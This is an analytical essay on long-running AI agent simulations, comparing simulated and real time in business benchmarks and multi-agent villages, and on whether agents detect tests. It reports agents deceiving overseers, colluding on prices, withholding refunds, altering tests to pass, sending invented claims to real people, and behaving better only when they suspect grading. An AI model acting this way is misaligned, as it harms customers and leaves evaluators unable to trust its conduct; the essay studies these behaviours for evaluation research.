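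Backlund and Petersson also asked whether agents stopped selling because their context windows had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day the window became full with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its window but stopped selling after 25. Its average and worst results are also identical, which suggests they come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81.

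The higher figure doesn't show that a full window caused the failures either. The filling of the window and the failure are both dated in simulated days, and a model that sends few messages a day will take more days to fill its window and to reach almost any other point in its run. Counting both events in messages would be a better test because it would remove the effect of pace on both.

Individual models provide more useful evidence. A full context window doesn't seem to cause the failure on its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, though its performance declined even with the smaller one. The best current models stay active all year, so this decline is now mostly limited to older models.

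In more recent tests, extra context still does not reliably help. *EcoGym* varied the window from 32 to 1,024 steps in a simulated online platform, where the agent takes one action a day to attract and keep users. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 128 steps, or about four months of actions, and got worse as the window grew further. Gemini 3 Flash improved, declined and then recovered at 1,024. If each step is one action, the longest window would hold the entire year, so Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger model, did worse when it could see everything it had done.

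Separate memory tools helped more in the vending business. A working memory raised Gemini 3 Flash's net worth by 78%, and an episodic memory, which stores past events, raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 68%. No single type of memory was best for both models or in all three businesses. This fits the idea that an agent needs the right parts of its history more than all of it.

*EcoGym* can't show which clock these effects follow, because it limits the agent to a fixed number of actions per day. After 200 days on the online platform, the agent has also had 200 chances to act. A problem that begins at that point could come from the date or from the length of the history.

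In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a supermarket with 96 products and decides when each simulated day ends. The best run from each of seven models lasted between 58 and 180 simulated days, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 completed all 180. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of about 24,000, compared with 132,000 for a rule-based program that had access to hidden information.

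The four shortest runs ended between days 58 and 73, but their decision counts differed much more. Grok 4.3 made roughly 550 direct tool calls, and GLM-5.1 made about 2,250. If growing context were the main cause, we might expect the runs to fail at more similar counts. The starting budget of 30,000 covers 50 days of rent, so a simpler explanation is that these shops never earned enough and ran out of money soon afterwards. That kind of failure depends on simulated time and need not involve any drift.

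*RetailBench* (2026), in its later version, identifies the lack of a consistent long-term policy as one of the models' three main weaknesses. The models dealt with between one and eight products a day, while a rule-based program dealt with 38. GPT-5.5 returned to 44% of products within a week of acting on them, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 99% for the program.

These figures are averages over whole runs, though, so an agent that neglected most of its shelves from the start would score as poorly as one that began carefully and became careless. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal, and it is better evidence of poor management than of drift. Comparing the first month with the last would help distinguish the two.

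### What a fast run can and cannot include

Fast runs are well suited to studying drift that follows the decision count, provided they contain enough decisions. A long simulated period may still contain too few. An agent that makes 500 decisions a day will make 182,500 in a year, and a simulated year with eight decisions a day covers less than 2% of them. A developer testing such an agent for drift would learn more from a simulated month with 500 decisions a day, or about 15,000 in all.

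A fast run can also include seasons and scheduled shocks, but their effects are hard to interpret when the run covers only one year. The date and the decision count rise together, so a drop in activity in November could be a response to the weather or the result of the agent's long history. Starting some runs in January and others in July would help separate the two. The season would be the likely cause if the drop always came in November, and the agent's history would be the likely cause if it always came after the same number of decisions.

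By design, compressed-time benchmarks leave out drift that depends on wall-clock time. A benchmark normally keeps the same model and tools throughout a run, while a business that used an AI agent for a real year would probably change its model at least once. The café in Stockholm did so after a few months. A replacement model might read the old model's notes and continue its habits, as some models did in the trading experiment. Single-agent runs also leave out norms that spread from one agent to another.

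Researchers can add some of these changes, for instance by replacing the model on day 180 and keeping the old model's notes. But they can only use models that already exist, and they can't know how customers and suppliers will change their behaviour after a year of dealing with AI agents, or what a developer will train into the next model after seeing how this one behaved.

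## Agent villages in simulated and real time

An agent village is a group of agents with lasting memory that share one environment for days or months. An agent that runs a simulated shop alone drifts mainly because of its own past actions and notes, but an agent in a village can also pick up habits and false beliefs from other agents.

### What neighbours add

Together, the agents in a village retain more information than any one of them does. When one agent loses a fact from its context window, another agent's notes or a public message may still contain it. These records may also contain mistakes that the agents who made them have forgotten. In Emergence World, the simulated town described earlier, agents can read each other's blogs and a public billboard.

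Agents also acquire reputations. Akkil and colleagues' program stores each agent's relationships, including labels such as "rival" and a level of trust, and inserts them into the agent's prompt every turn. An agent that robs a neighbour on day 2 may therefore still be distrusted on day 12, even if the victim no longer remembers the details.

Norms are shared expectations about how members of a group behave, and they can spread through imitation, retaliation or formal rules. A simple model shows which clock this spread might follow. Suppose each agent has k conversations a day, and picks up a habit with probability q whenever it talks to an agent that has it. If a share s of the village already has the habit, then:

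daily change in s = k × q × s × (1 − s)

Under this rule, a habit takes about 4.4/(kq) days to spread from 10% of the village to 90%. With q at 5%, that is 4.4 days if agents have 20 conversations a day, and about 11 hours if they have 200. In both cases, each agent has about 88 conversations during the spread. The model assumes that agents mix at random and never drop a habit, so real villages will differ from it.

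Agents also answer at different speeds. In a real-time village, a model that replies in 5 seconds can speak ten times while another spends 50 seconds thinking, so the others hear the faster model's views more often. An agent that wakes every few hours may find that a discussion is already over. *Fast Response or Silence*, a 2026 paper on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, examines how this kind of periodic activation affects the timing of conversations.

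A group can develop distinct habits without any of its agents changing, if similar agents gather in the same place. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) examined about 3.1 million posts from 100 days of Moltbook and attributed the distinct language of its communities to this kind of attraction. Moltbook's agents don't seem to remember their own past, which would make adaptation difficult, so the result may not apply to villages whose agents keep notes.

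### Four villages and their clocks

Park and colleagues report that simulating two days in Smallville with 25 agents took multiple real days and cost thousands of dollars in model-usage fees. Simulated time therefore ran no faster than real time, a compression ratio of at most 1. News of the Valentine's Day party reached about half the town in those two simulated days.

Skipping quiet hours, which speeds up a business simulation, works less well in a village because the program can skip an hour only if nobody is busy. If each agent has something to do in 10% of hours, independently of the others, a single agent leaves 90% of hours free to skip. With 25 agents, the figure is:

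0.9^25 ≈ 7%

Project Sid's ratio of about 70 comes from Minecraft, where a full day lasts 20 minutes, so 12 days take four hours. The agents acted in real time, and one that thought for ten seconds lost 12 minutes of game time. According to Akkil and colleagues, they nevertheless specialised in different roles and spread cultural norms, including a religion. Describing this as 12 days of social development mostly reflects the length of Minecraft's day, not how long the agents had to interact.

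Akkil and colleagues call the 15 days of Emergence World "real-time" in one place and "simulated time" in another. Both labels can be correct, because the town follows New York time. The logs run from 29 March to 14 April 2026, slightly more than 15 days, which also fits simulated time passing at the same rate as real time.

Agents in the AI Village work for only part of each weekday. They worked two hours a day at first, three from July 2025 and four from October 2025, according to a timeline from AI Digest, which runs the village. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents working eight hours a day in 2026.

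This arrangement is nearly the reverse of a frozen clock, because the agents are switched off for at least 16 hours a day while the world keeps moving. If a charity answers an email overnight, the agent finds the reply when it next starts work, much as an agent in Vending-Bench finds a supplier's reply.

Agents still make many decisions during working hours. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page on one long-serving agent, lists 358,414 computer actions in 2,038 active hours by late November 2026, or 176 an hour. If one message counts as one action, an agent working at that rate would take two to four eight-hour days to match the 3,000 to 6,000 messages of a Vending-Bench 2 run.

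### Five towns with the same rules

Each of the five towns in Emergence World had ten agents with roles such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and community anchor. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask for credits or steal them.

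The table combines the paper's results with crime totals from a company post by Akkil and colleagues. A crime is a completed punch, theft or act of arson.

| Model running the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, with 55–85% in favour |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | Very active, with close to 55% in favour |
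| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | A few proposals before the town collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes |

The Grok town turned violent within hours. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who hit back at once. Just over an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The paper reports that the whole population was gone within four days, but its daily log has entries for this town on six dates, which suggests the town lasted slightly longer.

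The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but did too little to keep themselves alive, and all died within seven days. Agents in the Gemini town kept committing crimes until the end, but none died.

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity, and eventually added 32 articles to the town's constitution. A 98% approval rate suggests that they rarely examined proposals critically. Some also lied, announcing that they had no credits and would shut down without help when the town's ledger showed credits in their accounts. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, more than in any other town, although many were copies of one plea sent to several neighbours.

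The towns diverged early. Akkil and colleagues had another model check every action for rule-breaking, and the next table shows its running totals. These are higher than the crime totals because they also include lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes.

| Town | 30 March (second date) | 4 April (seventh date) | 14 April (last date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 144 | 414, after the collapse | 414 |
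| Gemini | 29 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 23 | 127 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 23 | 23 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The towns ranked in the same order on the second date as on the seventh, but the order later changed. The Grok town led early, then collapsed, and the Gemini and mixed towns both overtook it. An observer who judged by the first two days would therefore have picked the wrong town as the most violent overall. Survival would also have been hard to predict, because the Gemini and mixed towns had similar totals on the second date, yet one kept all its agents while the other lost seven.

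The study's figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report the same general outcome, but the exact numbers varied. They chose cheaper models because the runs were long, so the companies' strongest models might behave differently.

The design also made crime easy. Agents had dedicated tools for theft and arson, which the researchers included to create moral dilemmas. The instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, but also said that violence was criminal. One role description told the agent to take what it could. These features were the same in all five towns, so they don't explain why the Grok and Claude towns differed, but they probably raised crime overall.

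### When different models share a town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, fewer than the 352 in the company's post, and two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of them. Akkil and colleagues compared each model's violations, as a share of its actions, with its record in a town of its own kind:

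| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Grok's tenfold drop is the largest change, far too large to be chance variation between individual actions.

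But the roles may explain part of the difference. The first fights in the Grok town involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, and Flora became the worst offender. Grok still ran Blackbox, which committed nine of Grok's ten violations. Comparing each character across the towns would be fairer than comparing averages over different sets of characters.

The evidence about Claude rests on a single episode. Kade, the risk researcher, broke no rules in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice, and on the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade's violations were the only ones in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there. If all ten agents in the Claude town were as active as Kade, they took about 18,000 actions. At a rate of one episode per 8,168 actions, the chance of seeing none in that town would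 be about 11%. The details of the episode support a social explanation better than the rates do, since no agent in the Claude town set fire to anything.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint, while the company's post more simply attributes the levelling off to the deaths of seven of the ten agents.

### What twenty months in the AI Village have shown

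The AI Village has changed mostly because new models have joined it. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget, which GPT-5.2 had not done. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 games in a chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished eight.

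These improvements came with new models, and there is less sign that an individual agent improves with experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025 and spent two weeks that summer believing it was trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places. In 2026 it decided that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts how the other agents persuaded it to run network tests, which disproved the theory in one afternoon. By then it had been running for more than 1,427 hours, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The retraction did not last long. A model-written summary from AI Digest describes the agent in November 2026 as still blaming its tools before checking them.

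Memory helps such beliefs persist. Kozobarich explains that when an agent condenses its notes, it often keeps a conclusion but drops the doubts attached to it, and later reads the conclusion as fact. Tekofsky gives an example in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026). Gemini 3.1 had noted some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were only talking to themselves. After it condensed its notes, the notes included a warning that reading those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

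In a group, one agent's mistake can become a shared belief. While planning an event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents believed it existed, and each wasted more than eight hours on it. On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. A later history of the village described the incident as a formative moment.

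The agents passed some false beliefs on to real people. They built a website to help people check which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents recorded it as a sign of support, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million people. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while promoting this website and a game. Most contained invented claims, though only dozens reached a real address.

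Binksmith says that agents must now get the organisers' approval before writing to anyone who hasn't written to them first, and that the organisers approve only messages that would be of substantial value to the recipient. This protects the public, but it means that the village no longer shows what agents would send unsupervised.

Agents had successes with people too. They raised $1,984 for charity in spring 2025 and brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco to hear a story they had written. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment but mistakenly left out a control group.

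The village doesn't provide a controlled comparison, even when the organisers repeat a goal. In 2026 they again asked the agents to raise money for charity, and more capable models raised only $510. Tekofsky doesn't think the models had become worse at fundraising. In 2025, the main donors were viewers, who could talk to the agents in the group chat. By 2026 the chat was closed to viewers, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty.

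The village also has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its notes with interface errors, which may have led it to blame the interface for the next failure. A fresh copy might not have developed that habit. A model's results also depend on the other agents, since a weak model can mislead a strong one. In a few trials, Tekofsky's team gave a village goal to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. The village therefore seems more useful for finding out what can happen than for measuring how well each model works.

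### Elapsed days or number of interactions

The Emergence World run lasted little more than two weeks. The Grok town collapsed in the first week, and the Claude agents had a working legislature within a day. The company wrote in its post on the project that its most valuable findings "surfaced only after weeks of autonomous operation", but this is too strong as a general claim about villages.

Other villages also changed quickly. In the AI Village, agents took five minutes to turn a proposed scavenger hunt into a project with buried time capsules, a dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a public world of AI agents where, within a week, a robbery started a lasting rivalry and a fake scripture grew into a belief system. Cognizant runs that world and chose the most striking stories, so its account shows how soon such things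 can happen but not how common they are.

Good norms can appear early as well. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours, although nobody had required them to. About two-thirds of the agents in the whole study used Claude models, and they may have learned this norm in training rather than during the twelve weeks.

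A four-day run of Emergence World would have missed several behaviours that appeared later. The checking model flagged nothing in the Claude town until 7 April, the tenth date in the log, and the false pleas for credits came after that. Kade retaliated on the tenth day. On the twelfth, Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, published a statistical study that cited earlier work by agents and made predictions to be checked later.

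They may have depended more on the number of interactions than on the number of days. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town over the same period. If it acted at a steady pace, it had taken about 2,750 actions in the mixed town by the time it retaliated, more than it took in the Claude town over the whole period. The two towns therefore differed in how much Kade had done, as well as in how its neighbours behaved.

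The Grok town's ten agents probably took only about 4,000 actions in total before the town collapsed, if its 183 crimes made up 4.6% of all actions, as the published rate suggests. Kade alone took slightly more than that in the mixed town. An agent working at Gemini 2.5 Pro's pace in the AI Village would take 4,000 actions in about 23 hours.

Elapsed time clearly affected survival. Energy fell with the town's clock, so the GPT-5-mini agents could starve while hardly interacting. In the Grok town, theft may have combined with elapsed time to reduce survival, because a robbed agent had fewer credits to recharge with before its energy ran out. The available counts aren't enough to determine how much elapsed time and theft each contributed.

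### The same village at two speeds

Akkil and colleagues' platform could test this, because it allows researchers to switch off the live weather and news. They could then rerun the Grok town with fewer actions per simulated day. In the original run, each agent took about 400 actions before the collapse, or roughly 90 a day. A second version could allow 30 a day and leave everything else unchanged:

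| What causes the collapse | 90 actions a day | 30 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed days | Day 4 or 5 | Day 4 or 5 |
| Number of interactions | Day 4 or 5 | About day 13 |

An early collapse in the second version would be hard to interpret, since agents with fewer actions would also have fewer chances to earn credits and recharge. A third version could keep the 30-action limit but make energy fall one-third as fast. If the second version collapsed around day 5 and the third around day 13, the energy rule would be the likely cause. Each version would need several runs, because one early fight could change when a collapse happens.

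Researchers could also run the calendar faster while keeping the number of actions per simulated day the same. If the clock stopped while each agent was thinking and the agents took turns in a fixed order, they would read the same kind of text at either speed, so there would be little reason to expect a different society.

The outcome could change if the simulated clock kept running while agents composed their replies. At 60 times real speed, an agent that needs 30 seconds to answer an insult replies half an hour later in the town's time, when its neighbours may already have taken sides. Agents running on the same model would all face a similar delay, but in a town with several models, the faster ones would speak more often, and their norms might spread further for that reason alone.

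The AI Village's organisers could instead vary the agents' working hours while keeping the goal, models and rules the same. An agent that works eight hours a day, rather than four, has twice as many chances to send a second email before the first gets an answer. Comparing the two would show whether extra decisions during the same real wait make agents more effective or just more likely to follow up too soon.

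## Whether the agent can tell that the time is simulated

Since a language model does no computing while it waits, there is a simple argument that compressing time is harmless:

1. A language model learns about time only from the text it receives, including timestamps.
2. A simulator can supply the same text that a real business would.
3. The model will therefore behave the same way in both.

Models often respond differently to identical text, so "the same way" has to mean "with the same probabilities". With that change, the conclusion follows if both premises are true. Good evidence supports the premise about text. A perfect simulator could satisfy the other premise, but current simulators mostly don't.

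### How well agents judge elapsed time

If a model could sense time other than through its text, it should judge durations well without a clock. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026) tested this with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In one experiment, the agents had to predict how many minutes they would need to rebuild existing software, and then rebuild it.

| Agent | Average prediction | Average actual time | Predictions within 1.5 times the actual time |
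|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% |

Opus 4.8's predictions were much more accurate than GPT-5.5's, but largely by luck. Both models tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the task, and Opus 4.8 happened to work for about that long. The researchers used an exponent to measure how closely predictions followed actual times. It would be 1 if predictions were proportional to actual times and 0 if the model always guessed the same time. It was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long raises the prediction by a factor of only 1.7.

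A wider set of 235 tasks gave similar results for newer models. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its working time about threefold and GPT-5.6 Sol about sevenfold, with the largest errors on short tasks.

Predictions also depend on how well a model understands the task, so asking about work it has already finished is a better test. The researchers copied completed sessions and asked how long the work had taken, giving the model less information each time. Agents with a clock tool were almost always right, and those without one were only a few percent off because their logs contained file dates and timings, which many of them searched for. Estimates were much worse when the model had only a transcript, and removing the timestamps doubled the error.

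Agents could still rank tasks by duration without timestamps, but transcript length alone predicted duration well (its correlation with actual running time was 0.91). Estimates made within the original session had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after the researchers controlled for length. Those sessions contained timestamps, however, so the result isn't evidence that agents have an internal sense of time.

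Agents in the AI Village also copied time estimates from one another. After an agent read another's estimate, its own typically differed by 2 minutes or less, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one case, an agent said it had worked for "80+ minutes" when the true figure was 74. A second agent confirmed the incorrect estimate within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

Even a clock doesn't help much if the model can't plan around it. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and three-quarters of the time they normally needed for a set of problems. On a competition mathematics test, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each finished only a third of the problems in time, though DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every problem and GPT-5.1 on 40%. Training raised the on-time rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 30% to 53%. During training, the researchers multiplied the model's writing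 time by a coefficient before reporting it, to imitate faster or slower hardware, so the model was learning to follow the reported time even when it differed from the real time.

A model's estimate of its remaining context window can be equally unreliable. Fortune (2025) describes tests by the software company Cognition in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much it had left and cut corners or left tasks unfinished. Giving it a window of 1 million tokens, while limiting actual use to 200,000, restored its normal behaviour because the model then estimated that it had enough room.

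These findings support the premise that models learn about time only from text. An agent that can't tell 20 minutes from 90 without timestamps is unlikely to sense that a simulated three-day delivery took ten minutes of computing. But an agent can be poor at judging durations and still notice an impossible date.

### What gives a fast simulation away

A fast simulation can contain many clues. Some come from the compression itself, while others would appear even if the simulation ran in real time.

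| Clue | Example | Caused by compression? |
|---|---|---|
| Instant jumps between days | A tool that skips to the next morning | Yes |
| Dates that clash with search results | A simulated March in which the newest web page is from June of the previous year | Yes |
| Computer clocks that disagree with the calendar | Files saved a simulated week apart but dated ten minutes apart | Yes |
| Prompt, tidy replies | Suppliers who all answer overnight | Partly |
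| Missing institutions | An FBI that never answers | No |
| A stated end date | A score based on the bank balance after one year | No |

The mismatch between search results and the simulated date grows as a run continues. Suppose a run starts in June and reaches the following March within a day of computing. An agent searching the real web will find no news, prices or product launches from the past nine simulated months. A designer could block recent pages or invent new ones, though invented pages would also have to agree with one another. Emergence World avoids the problem by not compressing time.

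Replies can look artificial because of their content as well as their timing. Auriel argues in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that models quickly recognise data built from templates and may then make less effort or look for shortcuts. Silence can also be a clue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's complaint to the FBI went unanswered because, as Petersson told Latent Space, nobody had programmed a reply. The model's messages became more frantic, so it evidently didn't take the silence as proof of a simulation, though a current model might.

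*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily a model can distinguish a test from real use. A judge model reads pairs of transcripts, one from a coding test and one from real use, and chooses the more realistic one. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the test, which would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

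An AI auditor that invented its tests from scratch had a win rate of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate to 32.8%. The judge also flagged tests as "too clean" much less often, though it flagged slightly more inconsistencies in the tool results, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of.

Real materials can't make every scenario believable, because a dramatic opportunity for misconduct can look like a test even in realistic surroundings. In one test, the model learned that its developers were about to shut it down and replace it, and it had a chance to interfere. The win rate was close to zero even with real materials. A more natural version of the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes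 the same problem in tests of whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research.

The coding tests lasted at most 60 turns, while a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, which gives the agent many more chances to notice something odd. If each simulated day has an independent probability c of producing a clue that the agent notices, the chance that it has noticed at least one after N days is:

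chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − c)^N

If c is 1%, the chance is 13% after two weeks and 97% after a year. Even at 0.1%, it reaches 31% after a year. A simulator that is convincing enough for a short test may therefore be inadequate for a long one. The agent might forget its suspicion when it restarts from its notes, or it might write the suspicion down and treat it as fact from then on.

### What agents do when they suspect a simulation

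Simulation awareness is an agent's belief, stated or acted on, that its surroundings are simulated. AI companies more often measure evaluation awareness, the agent's belief that somebody is testing it. The two beliefs often occur together but can affect behavior in opposite ways. An agent that thinks its customers aren't real may see no harm in cheating them, while one that thinks somebody is grading it may behave better than it otherwise would.

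Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation and sometimes reasoned about what punishments its designers might have programmed. It declined one plan to raise prices with a rival because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Before joining another price agreement, it considered whether anyone would report it, and noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour but no rule it could find against coordinating prices. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

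The model acted in opposite ways in these two cases, but both times it seems to have based its decision on what the simulation would punish. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude because it valued ethics and integrity more than short-term gains. Restraint that depends on a penalty could disappear once the agent discovers that there isn't one, which would be fairly easy in Vending-Bench Arena because the management never acted on complaints.

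Andon Labs says that Claude Fable 5's justifications for misconduct often relied on its awareness that it was in a simulation. For example, it considered withholding a customer's refund for a faulty product because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But it didn't always treat the simulation as permission. It described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", although it pursued price-fixing later in the same run.

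Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so. If its behavior depended only on whether the victims were real, it should have defrauded a simulated insurer as readily as it would cheat a simulated customer. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct. Alternatively, the model's training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price coordination.

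A model's comments about the simulation don't prove that awareness caused its conduct, because it might have decided to keep the money first and found an excuse afterwards. An experiment is better evidence. Backlund told Latent Space that the agent behaved worse when Andon Labs told it in its instructions that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. He gave no figures, and the agent may have read the statement as permission, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent's own suspicion would matter.

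The founders compare this to a person killing characters in a video game, which doesn't worry anyone much because people can tell games from real life. Petersson isn't convinced that models can always tell the difference, and Backlund wonders whether an agent might carry its "simulation mode" into a real business.

Some evidence suggests that models mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and that it was more suspicious of real conversations containing harmful requests. When they sent the opening messages of such conversations to Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both models wrote at least once that they might be in a test, though this happened in only about 1% of responses.

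The same researchers tested whether greater realism changed how the model behaved. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix software without altering its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. More realistic surroundings made no significant difference to how often the model cheated by changing the tests. The surroundings may not have been convincing enough, since even the improved versions won only about a third of their comparisons. Awareness may also matter less in this kind of task, because altering a test doesn't harm an identifiable person whom the model could dismiss as simulated.

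When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model became more deceptive. This suggests that some of its good conduct in tests depended on recognising them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports concerning signs of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how its answers would be graded, but says the effects on behaviour appeared modest.

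### How much written reasoning reveals

The simplest way to check whether a model is aware that its situation is artificial is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this reasoning through part of o3's training at OpenAI. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the training included no alignment tests, so the model wasn't simply learning to recognise tests it had trained on.

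Researchers can miss a model's awareness of a test or simulation even when it appears in the text. Models in the OpenAI study used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be observing or grading them. They also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, when discussing evaluations or deception in general. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual reading, and a search for "test" or "simulation" would have missed many of them.

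A decline in such comments is even harder to interpret. In one test, a model had an incentive to falsify records. Between a late stage of this training and o3's release, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

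Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company didn't publish full results from tests involving blackmail and other extreme situations, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card's explanation. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic assumed that it usually recognised them even when it didn't say so. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

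Newer models still show signs of knowing when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Different measures of the same model can also give conflicting results. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that one measure found more written awareness of being tested than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite.

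A suspicion that appears in a model's written reasoning is still fairly good evidence that the model was suspicious, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, but a model could describe its next action accurately and leave out its belief that the customer is simulated. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related argument that reading the text misses reasoning that never appears there and so underestimates evaluation awareness.

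Models seem to rarely reason about grading or oversight in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from its staff's use of Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover different models from the o3 results, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much tests increase awareness. Still, a simulation in which the agent often comments on graders is probably a poor imitation of ordinary use.

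### What a misbehaving run can show

What a run reveals about an agent's conduct with real people depends on what the agent believed at the time.

| What the agent believed | If it misbehaved | If it behaved well |
|---|---|---|
| The customers were real | It was willing to harm people it thought were real | It probably had some reason to treat real people well |
| The customers weren't real, and nobody was grading its conduct | It might treat real people better | It didn't need a real victim or an observer to behave well |
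| Somebody was grading its conduct | It either ignored the risk or thought the grader wanted misconduct | It might behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching |

Fable 5's refund decision fits the second row best. Opus 4.8 refused to collude because it might be penalized, which fits the third. Neither decision is a reliable guide to how the model would act in a real shop. Fable 5 might have paid a real customer, and Opus 4.8 might have colluded if it had been confident it wouldn't be caught.

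A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty awareness can create. Let a be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a simulation, s its misconduct rate in those runs, and r its misconduct rate when it thinks the situation is real. The overall rate m is then:

m = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Suppose researchers observe misconduct in 30% of runs but don't know how awareness affected it. The possible values of r are:

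| Share of runs with awareness | Possible misconduct rate when the agent thinks it is real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22–33% |
| 50% | 0–60% |
| 90% | 0–100% |

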